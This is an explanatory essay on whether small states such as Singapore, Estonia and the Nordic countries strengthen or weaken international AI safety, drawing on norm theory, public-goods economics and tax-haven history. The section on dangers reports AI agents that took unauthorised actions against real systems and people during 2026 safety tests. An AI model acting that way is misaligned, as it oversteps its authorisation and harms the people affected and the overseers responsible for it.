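# Small states in international AI safety: norm setters or weak links

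## What small states have to do with AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because its makers lose control of it. Almost all the companies that build the most capable AI models are in the United States and China, so most writing on the subject is about those two countries. The other 190 or so states buy the models, host some of the computers that run them, pass laws and vote at the United Nations. Most of these states are small, and governments and researchers disagree about whether small states make AI safer, make it more dangerous or have little effect.

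Singapore shows how a small state can look like both a norm setter and a possible weak link. In September 2026 its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, joined 21 other leaders in signing a call for control of the most advanced models, which the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Eight weeks later the United States put Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil under new licence rules for AI chips. In the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with buyers whom US law forbids to have them. Singapore's ministries replied that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

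The same country has now helped write a proposed safety standard and appeared on a list of suspected leaks, and the two descriptions lead to very different policies towards it. This does not prove hypocrisy, because smugglers can use a port whose government disapproves of smuggling, and a leader's signature on a joint statement does not add warehouse inspectors.

### Which states count as small

A small state can be defined by its population. Singapore helped found the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations, in 1992 for countries with fewer than 10 million people. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Visit to Singapore by Permanent Representatives to the United Nations* (2026), puts the forum's membership at 108, more than half of the 193 UN members. The limit applies only when a country joins, so some members now exceed it, such as Zambia, which has about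 20 million people. The World Bank uses a lower limit of 1.5 million.

Population is easy to count but is a poor measure of power. Qatar and Burundi both belong to the Forum, but they differ greatly in their ability to buy AI chips. The other definition therefore counts a state as small if it has little power compared with the states it deals with. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses this definition. It describes small states as countries that often depend on larger powers for security, markets and technology, which leaves them open to pressure. Its examples include the 2017 blockade of Qatar by Arab neighbours and the 2022 dispute between Lithuania and China.

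Almost any country looks small beside the United States under the relational definition, so the definition is useful only when applied to a specific issue. Indonesia has some 280 million people and is the largest country in South-East Asia, yet its companies that want advanced chips need ones that American firms design and an American agency licenses. On that issue, and for the purposes of AI safety, Indonesia has the same problem as a small state.

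"Middle power" is a different idea. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition, though they usually look at military and economic means, regional influence and conduct in international bodies. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of the most advanced models but has a market, regional influence or body of rules that gives it some power over how companies use them. France and Canada are borderline cases because the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere train general-purpose models, though below the paper's threshold. Kenya and Nigeria count because they are drafting demanding rules for AI providers.

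A "small" state lacks power, while a "middle power" in the AI sense has some influence but no leading AI company. The categories can overlap because the second has no minimum population, and Singapore fits both. Much of the argument about what small states can do comes from writing about middle powers, and it does not always apply to small states because Germany and Canada can do things that Iceland cannot.

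The states below come up repeatedly. Singapore's population figure is for June 2026 and comes from *S’pore population rises 1.6% to 6.21 million* (Ng, 2026). The others are rounded United Nations estimates for 2023.

| State | Population | Small by population? | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.4 million | Yes | Signatory of the September call |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | Yes | Digital government; NATO cyber defence centre |
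| Ireland | 5.2 million | Yes | European base of large US technology firms |
| Norway | 5.5 million | Yes | Convenor, with Finland, of leaders' talks on AI |
| Finland | 5.6 million | Yes | The same talks; the LUMI supercomputer |
| Singapore | 6.2 million | Yes | Diplomacy, data centres, its own models, chip trade |
| Switzerland | 8.9 million | Yes | The Alps supercomputer |
| United Arab Emirates | 11 million | In the Forum, but now over its limit | Large AI data-centre projects |
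| Netherlands | 18 million | No, only by relation | Machines that print advanced chips |
| Malaysia | 35 million | No, only by relation | Data centres; US chip rule |
| Thailand | 72 million | No, only by relation | Data centres; US chip rule |
| Indonesia | 281 million | No, only by relation | US chip rule |

The best-known example of small countries whose rules matter far from home comes from shipping. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register a large share of the world's merchant ships.

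### The dangers and the technical terms

Three kinds of danger matter here. People may misuse AI to break into computer systems or to make biological, chemical or other weapons. AI systems may act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, a danger specialists call loss of control. Armed forces may use AI in ways that make war more likely or more destructive.

Loss of control used to be the most speculative of these, but it is less so now. In July 2026, as Schwab and colleagues recount, the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they help explain why heads of government were signing statements about control two months later.

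People disagree most about what "safety" means when it comes to military use. The American chip rule exists to keep computing power from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among its concerns. In the US government's view, a chip that reaches a Chinese laboratory is in itself a loss of safety. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would first want to know how carefully that laboratory tests its models, and would ask the same about American laboratories.

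A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Since capability is hard to write into law, legislators often use the amount of calculation in training as a stand-in. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second on the kind of arithmetic that AI training uses. At that rate, one chip would take roughly 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand would take about 116 days. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at their peak.

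Ten thousand chips fit in one large data centre, which can be built almost anywhere with enough electricity, so a country with no frontier company can still host a frontier-sized training run. The training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations is also fixed while the frontier advances, so a national project could one day cross it and still trail the best models by years.

Compute is the calculating power used to train AI models and then run them for users. It comes from specialised chips, mostly in data centres. An export control is a law that forbids shipping certain goods abroad without a government licence. American controls on AI chips still apply after the first sale, so a trader who resells a server from one foreign country to another can break US law without entering the United States. The controls have been harder to apply to customers who use chips without moving them. A company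 in China can rent chips in Malaysia over a network, which is called remote access. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes Chinese companies training models this way.

A sovereign model is one that a government builds or funds so that its country depends less on foreign ones. One example is Singapore's SEA-LION, which is designed for South-East Asian languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) notes that SEA-LION's promoters say it does better in Indonesian languages than the leading companies' models. The paper also warns that "sovereign" has become a sales term. Firms now sell governments sovereign clouds and models that may leave the buyer as dependent on foreign suppliers as before.

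The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. A sovereign model may be open-weight or closed. This matters for safety because a small country's closed model mostly affects its own users, while an open one is available worldwide from the day of release.

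### What a small state can bring

In the UN General Assembly, Iceland's vote counts for as much as India's, and the 108 members of the Forum of Small States would make a majority if they voted together. They seldom do, because their interests differ too much, and a General Assembly resolution on AI would bind nobody. It is more practical for small states to propose texts that neither Washington nor Beijing could put forward without the other suspecting a trick. Singapore has tried this more than once. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it too late to ask for a pause in AI development and wanted institutions that set safeguards and standards. A framework convention is a treaty that fixes aims and institutions first and leaves the detailed duties for later, as the UN climate convention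 did. In October, Prime Minister Wong followed with a plan for countries to share lessons from serious AI incidents, which he presented at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

A small state also controls the territory where AI infrastructure stands. RSIS counts more than 70 data centres in Singapore and more than 25 undersea cables, and argues that the more deeply a small state embeds itself in the AI supply chain, the more a larger power would lose by coercing it. This is plausible, since a state that hosts a data centre can refuse it building permits and electricity, or send police inside. But the host also needs chips that it cannot make, and the November rule shows that the supplier can attach conditions or stop selling. The host may not know what the machines are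 doing either, because the building, the servers and the model running on them may each belong to a different foreign company.

A small state can also build its own model or pass its own laws. The wish for a national model is understandable. RSIS quotes a developer in the region who asks, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Laws are more common, but they can do less than they appear to. Developers determine what a model can do when they train it, and every product that other firms build on the model inherits those abilities. A government without a frontier developer can regulate the hospital or bank that uses the model, but the decisions that made the model dangerous or safe were made in another country, by companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, "it cannot license or tax". Many governments also regulate less than they could. Of the provisions that Schwab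 and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions, 22 percent were in binding law.

### Three views, and where they part

On the norm-setter view, small states can raise safety standards for everyone because they can propose rules that rival great powers would not accept from each other. RSIS calls them "honest brokers" with growing standing in AI governance, citing Singapore and the Nordic countries.

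On the weak-link view, small states leave gaps that let chips, models and lax rules spread, and a gap in one country makes every country less safe, because an AI model can do harm far from where it was trained. The Bureau of Industry and Security acts on a version of this view when it says it will look for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict their trade.

On one view, small states make little difference to AI safety, for better or worse, because a few companies and two governments decide how frontier models develop. According to Schwab and colleagues, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that international agreements cannot bind a United States that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should work on how people use AI instead.

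Leicht is writing about middle powers, but if he is right about Germany and Canada, he is presumably right about Estonia. The best reply from those who see small states as norm setters is that he misjudges how rules spread. Small countries have promoted weapons treaties that the great powers refused to sign. If those treaties changed the great powers' behavior anyway, it matters much less that the United States will not sign an AI convention soon. Otherwise, the proposals from Singapore and the Nordic governments are mostly symbolic.

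Some chips do reach forbidden buyers through third countries. Whether this makes a small state a weak link depends on how much computing power reaches those buyers through it, whether they would have obtained it elsewhere, and whether the government could have stopped the trade. Pressure makes sense if a government ignores the trade because data centres bring investment, but a country with too few customs officers needs help, and threatening it may achieve nothing. Similarly, a small country's weak AI law endangers others only if developers actually move there to take advantage of it, or if its companies release something harmful that stronger rules would have stopped.

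A small state can be both a norm setter and a weak link. Its government can write good rules for testing AI but police its ports badly, and it can do both without much effect on what the largest laboratories build next year. Singapore, for example, may turn out to be a norm setter in diplomacy and a weak link in the chip trade.

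## The case that small states can set AI safety norms

The view that small states can change how powerful ones behave rests on research about norms, much of which goes back to Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They asked how a rule that hardly anyone accepts comes to be taken for granted. They define a norm as a standard of proper behaviour that a community shares, whether or not it is law. Governments that break a norm meet disapproval and usually feel obliged to explain themselves. When the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as evidence that a norm against mines already existed, because governments don't justify conduct that nobody objects to.

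### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, a few people with strong views about proper conduct, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, became a norm entrepreneur after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medics and the wounded as neutral. He had to persuade generals not to keep captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war.

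In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm largely because other governments have, and need not be convinced by the original argument. They want to belong and to look legitimate abroad, which helps them at home, and their leaders want to be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit and professional training, and public debate about it dies down, as it has over whether medics deserve protection in war.

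The norm cascade is the attractive part for small states because it depends mostly on reputation, and a country can praise or embarrass another without an army or an AI industry.

### A third of the world's states

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before about a third of all states have adopted it. Their fullest example is votes for women. The campaign began at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and by 1930 twenty countries, about a third of those then in existence, had given women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years, and governments now acted even where no movement at home demanded it. New Zealand and Finland were among the first, ten to twenty years ahead of Britain and the United States.

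A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64 states. The 108 members of the Forum of Small States could pass that number without any large country. The 22 leaders who signed the September call for control of frontier AI make up about a third of that number, and signing a call is a much weaker commitment than adopting a rule.

The one-third figure deserves less weight than it tends to get. Finnemore and Sikkink offer it as a tentative hypothesis, and they admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. They also claim only that cascades rarely start before a third of states have joined, not that one will start once a third have. The suffrage example is also complicated by new states. If twenty countries were a third of the world's states in 1930, there were about sixty in all, yet some 68 had adopted the norm by 1950. Several of the late adopters must have been new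 states, which can presumably write a rule into a constitution more easily than an old state can change an established practice.

It also matters which states join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the aim of the norm cannot be properly achieved without it. About 60 states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and by their count 124 joined the treaty that December (they write "ratified", but the states were signing). Between those dates, France and Britain, which both made mines, came to support the ban. A country that neither made nor used mines would not have been critical. Moral standing can also make a state critical, and their example is South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Support doesn't have to be unanimous, since the landmine norm spread even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

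### How small states gain influence

Research on small states in diplomacy explains why a government in Tallinn or Singapore should be the one to start a norm. Nauru has one ambassador and a secretary at the UN, while the United States has a mission of about 200, according to Lehigh University's *The Power of Persistence*. A delegation of two cannot cover everything, so it picks a few subjects and gets good at them. Marx, Simon and De Man drew on more than 70 interviews with practitioners from nine small countries and regions, including Singapore and Finland, and found that this kind of specialisation was these governments' main way of adapting to a changing world. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018), a review of the field, calls the result issue-specific power, meaning that a country that is weak overall can be strong on the few questions it cares about most.

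Specialists can then change what an argument is about. *Norm entrepreneurship and diffusion 'from below' in international organisations* (Corbett, Xu and Weller, 2019) draws on more than 80 interviews to show how the world's smallest states gained benefits by skilfully presenting themselves as vulnerable. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Manoeuvring at the Margins* gathered the views of more than 80 trade negotiators from 30 small states and concluded that such countries can have a decisive influence on trade talks, partly by reframing issues and building coalitions. The negotiators were judging their own work, so they may have overstated their influence, and they also reported threats from larger states. Singapore has also used framing in AI safety by proposing that countries share lessons from AI incidents, which is much easier to agree to than a limit on training.

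Equal votes in the General Assembly also help small states, according to *Alternative Ways of Global Governance* from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. In the European Union, where big members have more votes, Panke's *The Influence of Small States in the EU* counted 19 of the then 27 members as having few votes and studied how they made up for it. Small states tend to do best where votes are equal or everyone must agree, and where they start persuading others early, alone or as a group.

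Costa Rica's campaign for a right to a clean environment shows what a vote can lead to. The General Assembly recognised the right despite opposition from China and other major powers, and communities have since cited the resolution in lawsuits from Thailand to the United States, according to Lehigh University. AI has offered fewer such openings so far, because governments hold much of their discussion of it at summits and leaders' meetings, where nobody votes.

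Much of the work of setting norms happens before any vote. In *Who Sets the Agenda?*, Arias (2023) compiled 21,159 entries on UN ambassadors and their deputies from 1946 to 2018 and compared them with 1,476 proposals for the General Assembly's agenda. Small states keep their ambassadors in New York longer, and countries with experienced ambassadors propose more agenda items and host more side meetings. To test whether experience was the cause, Arias looked at ambassadors who died in office, since a death has nothing to do with a change of policy. When a novice took over, the country became less active.

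This is the best evidence for the norm-setter view because it covers every UN member, including those that had no success. But it measures activity, and getting an item on the agenda falls far short of creating a rule that the United States obeys. Arias argues that large states can use their money and military power more easily in the later stages, when votes are public.

Chairing a negotiation gives a state even more influence, because the chair usually writes the drafts. From 2021 to 2025, Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, chaired a UN working group on the security of digital technology. The group was open to all member states and worked by consensus, so any of them could block a text. It held eleven sessions, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. By the end, members had agreed on three annual reports, a final report, a worldwide directory of government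 contact points and a permanent successor body, according to *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

Getting Russia and the United States to agree on anything about cyberspace in those years was an achievement. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) also describes it as a major one, but raises serious concerns about what was given up to reach agreement. When a text needs consensus, the chair tends to secure it by removing whatever the most reluctant state will not accept.

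Hosting gives a small state some of the same advantages, since the host chooses the guests and often the agenda. Norway built much of its reputation this way, most famously with the secret Israeli-Palestinian talks of 1993. Ingebritsen (2002), in *Norm Entrepreneurs*, treats all five Nordic countries as militarily weak, economically dependent states that deliberately promote norms on the environment, conflict resolution and aid. Their influence is known as "social power", the ability to offer a model that others want to follow. In a later book, Ingebritsen traces it to their legitimacy and domestic politics. Sceptics answer that some of this is marketing, and the subtitle of *Fantasy, Distinction, Shame* refers to the Nordic "Good State" brand. A brand can still help a mediator if both parties believe in it.

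A state can promote norms without being neutral. *Let Them Roar* (Adamson and Homburger, 2019) uses Estonia and the Netherlands, both NATO members, as its examples of small states that promote norms for cyberspace. Estonia had suffered a large cyberattack in 2007, so its diplomats spoke from experience. *Small States and Big Ideas* (2015) finds that NATO membership both helped and limited Estonia. These cases are encouraging for most small states, which have an ally or a dominant supplier and could never pass as neutral on AI.

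### Why rivals might need a go-between

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives a reason to think that AI suits intermediaries better than most subjects do. The argument starts from the fact that nobody fully understands how large AI models arrive at their outputs, even with access to the models' parameters. The usual methods of explanation tend to produce plausible accounts after the fact, and two methods can contradict each other about the same output. Companies and governments add secrecy because they are competing.

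Regulators approve drugs based on trials and monitor them afterwards, even when nobody can say exactly how the drugs work. Tran expects AI to be regulated the same way, which would shift power to whoever runs the audits, certificates and disclosure rules that others trust. The United States and China cannot verify each other's claims, so a technically capable country on good terms with both could offer to check them.

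Tran calls such countries technological swing states and compares three of them. One, South Korea, delays and hedges. It makes most of the world's memory chips, sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024, and is an American ally. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants. The temporary waivers gave the companies time before they had to commit billions of dollars one way or the other.

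Singapore works with each power on particular tasks without joining either side, a strategy called selective alignment. Because its strengths are in data rules, cybersecurity and standards, it can enter and leave partnerships more easily than a country that has invested mainly in factories. Its Model AI Governance Framework, first issued in 2019, adapts international practice to local conditions. Singapore also uses audits and certification to connect the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with technical standards and South-East Asian data rules.

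India practises what Tran calls normative intermediation. It tries to change which aims are treated as important, while Singapore makes systems easier to check. When India hosted the G20 summit of large economies in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds that language in later negotiations.

This is a weaker case for small states than it appears. Of the three countries, only Singapore is small. South Korea's waivers protected Korean factories and had little to do with safety, and by mid-2025 American officials were already discussing revoking them. India can shift an agenda partly because it has more than a billion people. Tran acknowledges that the analysis is an initial exploration of selected cases, and that a central position in a network does not translate directly into leverage.

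The argument also combines two different problems. Nobody can read a neural network for mathematical reasons, whereas China cannot see what an American laboratory is training because the work is secret. A trusted auditor can help with the second problem only if both sides give it access. A certificate for a bank's chatbot is useful to the bank's customers but gives Beijing no information about the next frontier model.

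### What Singapore's ministers argue

Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, made the political case for small states at a cybersecurity conference on 15 October 2026. According to *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* (Chee, 2026), he argued that even the superpowers will never control every layer of the technology, so some interdependence will always remain. He said that no government or company can deal alone with loss of human control, criminal misuse or conflicts that escalate at machine speed, so consensus has to include small and developing countries. As evidence that agreement is still possible, he cited the UN working group that Singapore had chaired.

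The cyber precedent is partly fair, since the great powers did agree to a text. But they agreed only to a directory, some reports and a forum for further talks. They would have to give up much more to accept a limit on how their companies train AI.

Balakrishnan seems aware that small states must persuade companies as well as governments. He compared technology companies, with some hesitation, to the British and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies and negotiated treaties. He also asked for a new compact between governments, companies and the wider world. *The Straits Times* reported that Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore to evaluate AI models. Tran's go-between would also need an agreement with a Chinese developer.

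### The norms that never spread

A weakness of the norm life cycle is that scholars built it from successful norms. Finnemore and Sikkink reasoned inductively from existing research, and researchers who want to know how norms spread tend to study norms that did. If each of those norms had the support of a third of states at some point, that shows very little, because every norm that becomes nearly universal passes that mark. To know whether a third matters, one would have to count the norms that got that far and stalled.

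The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied issues that campaigners never took up. One concerns children born of wartime rape, whom the main human rights organisations largely left off their agendas although the victims were plainly innocent. Carpenter argues that a few large organisations at the centre of campaigning networks act as gatekeepers, and that an issue they turn down rarely gets much further. If she is right, a small state that can put an item directly on the UN agenda is valuable because it can bypass the gatekeepers. The proposals we hear about, on AI as on other issues, would also be only those that made it through this selection.

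Finnemore and Sikkink write that many norms never reach a tipping point, and their best example is temperance. Many of the same people campaigned with similar energy against alcohol and for women's suffrage, but only suffrage spread. Finnemore and Sikkink draw on Sikkink and Margaret Keck's explanation that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm with a short chain of cause and effect, or when they promise legal equality. Other scholars disagree. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, denies that these weapons are any more terrible than others and emphasizes that campaigners could attach the ban to an older one on poison.

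By Keck and Sikkink's test, the prospects for AI safety norms are mixed. A chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide fits the test almost exactly. Loss of control over a future system fits it badly, because the causal chain from a training run to a victim is long and people dispute every link. Price's account is more favorable to norms on loss of control, because they could build on older ones, above all the widely shared idea that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. If these theories are right, small states should get further with rules on children and on military command than with limits on training.

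### When the critical states refuse

For rules about building frontier models, the critical states are the United States and China. If Iceland banned dangerous training runs, none would stop. The landmine norm survived an American refusal to join, but France and Britain had joined and could set an example for other producers. If neither the United States nor China accepts a norm on frontier models, it will not include any of the states whose conduct it was meant to change. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has this problem, with more than 70 parties and no nuclear-armed state among them.

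Refusal by the great powers can even speed up adoption by other countries. Leaders of smaller countries win praise for acting where the large ones will not, which is one explanation for how quickly the bans on landmines and cluster munitions spread. For frontier AI, though, the signatures that count are those of the United States and China, and this process adds only those of other countries. Small states could still hope for the effect Finnemore and Sikkink saw when the United States, which had rejected the landmine ban, nevertheless felt it had to explain why it wanted to keep using mines in Korea.

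However, which states are critical depends on the norm, and this gives small states more influence. A rule about AI in hospitals needs the support of the countries where those hospitals are. A rule about who may buy the most advanced chipmaking machines cannot work without the Netherlands, and one about renting chips to unidentified foreign customers needs Malaysia and Singapore. These countries can make a difference without first persuading Washington or Beijing, and their refusal would seriously weaken the rules that depend on them.

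Norms can also reach companies without passing through their governments. Finnemore and Sikkink mention that environmental campaigners went directly to McDonald's about its sandwich boxes. Similarly, a frontier developer could report its incidents to Singapore because its customers had come to expect it, even if neither great power had endorsed that norm. This only works while the developer wants something small states can offer, such as customers, data-centre sites or a good reputation, and its own government does not forbid it to comply.

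## The case that small states are weak links in AI safety

People who see small states as weak links focus on the states that don't adopt a rule, while supporters of the norm-setter view focus on those that do. If a third of the world's governments forbade companies to rent chips to customers they cannot identify, campaigners could fairly call it a success, but an anonymous customer could still try to rent chips in about 129 other countries.

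The argument that small states are weak links depends on three claims, any of which could be wrong. First, for some dangers, everyone is only as safe as the least careful country allows. Second, small states have more reason than large ones to be careless, because they keep the profits while most of the harm falls abroad. Third, outsiders have trouble correcting a state that puts profit ahead of safety, because each state writes its own laws.

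### Adding up, best effort and weakest effort

A public good is something that benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Economists used to assume that the supply of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions often combine in other ways. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n countries and X is the protection they all get, the main cases are:

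- Sum of all efforts: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Best single effort: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Weakest effort: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The economist Scott Barrett applied these formulas to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, wherever they happen. Polio vaccines came from the best single effort, since researchers in the United States developed them and the whole world uses them. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort, because if it survives in one country it can return to all the others. Smallpox lasted longest in Somalia, which had its last case in 1977. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* suggests that an eradication campaign there would probably fail today, since Somalia's government fell in 1991.

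Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out how self-interested parties behave under each formula. Party i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. It chooses its effort xᵢ to get the most from

vᵢ · P(X) − cᵢ · xᵢ

where P(X) is the probability that the system works. When efforts add up, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost (vᵢ/cᵢ) does all the work and the rest ride free. When only the weakest effort counts, anything a party does beyond the lowest level is wasted, so everyone comes down to match the most reluctant party. The party with the lowest ratio then sets the level for all.

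Varian's result about programmers and system administrators also applies to countries. The state that gains least from safety, relative to the burden of providing it, determines everyone's safety. Other states then have no reason to be more careful than it is. And if the burden varies between parties, a weakest-effort system becomes less reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very burdensome.

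Hirshleifer, however, expected free riding to be mildest under the weakest-effort formula, because a party that slacks off also lowers its own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* found that people in experiments behaved this way. Varian likewise shows that parties with identical benefits and costs can reach the best outcome without fines. Problems arise when one party has much less at stake than the rest, so the weak-link view needs evidence that small states have less at stake.

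### Which formula fits AI

Theft of a model's weights comes closest to the weakest-effort case. A developer that runs its model in ten countries must defend every copy, because a thief needs to steal only one. Barrett's example of drug resistance is similar. A resistant germ that evolves in one careless country spreads to the others, and this cannot be undone. But a state can be the weak link here only if there is a copy of the weights on its territory, and even then the company is responsible for much of the security.

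Diverted chips fall between the sum and the weakest effort. In a 1985 correction to the original article, Hirshleifer wrote down a formula for such cases:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the efforts run from smallest to largest, and each has a weight w. If every weight is 1, the total is the ordinary sum. If the first weight is 1 and the others are 0, only the weakest effort counts. For chips, the least careful country should get the largest weight, because smugglers will go there first. The other countries still matter, because one country can rarely supply everything the smugglers want.

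AI safety looks like a weakest-effort problem again if a single reckless developer can build a system powerful enough to harm people everywhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this position in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country, though they note that frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips, which rules out most countries as hosts for now.

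Success in research on how to keep AI under control depends on the best single effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable method and publishes it, everyone can use it, however little other countries contributed.

### An example with ten host states

Suppose ten states host data centres that rent out computing power. Nine of them catch 95 percent of illicit customers and the tenth catches 10 percent. An illicit customer who picks a state at random has an 86.5 percent chance of being caught, but one who knows which state is weakest can go there and face a 10 percent chance.

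Raising the nine careful states from 95 to 99 percent would bring the average to 90.1 percent, and so would raising the tenth from 10 to 46 percent. Only the second change would affect the informed evader, whose risk would rise from 10 to 46 percent. A government that judges progress by the average could mistakenly spend its whole improvement budget on the nine careful states.

However, an evader can use only the chips that the weak host has. If the tenth state has only 500 chips as fast as the H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than six years even at peak speed, and the model would be long out of date by then. A weak host with few chips is therefore a small problem when the evader wants to train a frontier model. It is a bigger problem when the evader has stolen a finished model and only wants to run it, because that takes far fewer chips.

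Customers who rent chips over a network can easily switch countries because prices differ little. A laboratory that wants to escape a safety law, however, has to move staff and find electricity, and it may lose customers at home. The 10 percent figure therefore describes remote access much better than it describes a developer's choice of where to locate.

Strict states are also less secure than they look. If an evader sets up five front companies and each has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past a strict state's checks, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23 percent. In the statistics, some leaks through a strict state would look like bad luck, while the same leaks through a lax state would look like a result of its policy.

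### Why a state might sell lax rules

Suppose a lax rule earns a country 200 million dollars a year and causes 10 billion dollars of harm, spread evenly across the world's population. A state with 8 million people, about 0.1 percent of that population, would bear 10 million dollars of the harm and come out 190 million ahead. A country with 4 percent of the world's people, roughly the share of the United States, would bear 400 million and lose 200 million. The dollar figures are invented, but the difference between the two outcomes comes entirely from population.

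The calculation changes if a government believes the harm might include the death of its own citizens. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, reports that many middle powers and emerging economies see rogue AI agents, cyberattacks and biological threats as remote, or as less urgent than economic and political concerns. They worry more about depending on foreign suppliers. A government that thinks this way has a low v in Varian's formula even if the true danger to its people is high.

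Tax havens show that some states, and territories with considerable autonomy, use their right to write their own laws to attract foreign clients, as Palan describes in *History of tax havens*. They typically combine low or no tax for non-residents, easy company registration and legally protected secrecy. In *Outlaw Heaven*, Dainoff calls this a conscious development strategy for places that lack the resources or population for the usual strategies. Flag-of-convenience states do something similar with ship registration.

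Sellers can earn a large income even at a low price. Laffitte reports in *The market for tax havens* that registering a trust in the Cayman Islands costs 500 dollars, plus 500 dollars a year to keep it, yet the offshore sector brought in a third of the islands' tax revenue in 2020. Success also attracts imitators. Palan recounts how Vanuatu, Nauru, the Cook Islands, Tonga and Samoa copied the laws of earlier havens and then competed so hard for clients that some earned very little.

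A state could sell lax AI rules in the same way, by letting data centres rent out computing power without checking who their customers are, or by promising developers that nobody will inspect their models. This business would be harder to start than offshore banking, because a data centre needs land, a lot of electricity and chips that the United States may refuse to license. The Caymans passed their main offshore laws in the 1960s and had the world's fourth-largest financial centre by 2008, because bank deposits can move anywhere by electronic message.

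### The campaign against tax havens

The OECD found tax havens hard to stop. Sharman's *Havens in a storm* (2006) recounts its campaign against them, and Kudrle's *The OECD's Harmful Tax Competition Initiative and the Tax Havens* describes the result in its subtitle, "From Bombshell to Damp Squib". The OECD threatened sanctions in 1998 and published a blacklist of 35 jurisdictions in June 2000. Eden and Kudrle argue that it was treating them as "renegade states", meaning states whose practices matter to an international regime and break its norms.

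*Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens* (Sullivan 2007) follows Sharman's account of what happened next. The havens organised and lobbied, with support from an American pressure group. In May 2001 the United States, which had led the campaign against them, withdrew its support. Many havens then promised reforms under the "Isle of Man clause", which let them wait until every other listed haven and every OECD member had promised the same. Luxembourg and Switzerland, both OECD members, were unwilling to do so, so the promises did not bind the havens to act. By 2007, deposits in the Caymans had tripled. Full exchange of tax information would have required some 990 bilateral agreements, but only about 15 existed.

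The clause follows from the weakest-effort formula, so it need not be purely cynical. A haven that reforms alone loses its clients to another haven, and the tax authorities gain nothing. States that host data centres could make the same argument about checks on customers, with some justification.

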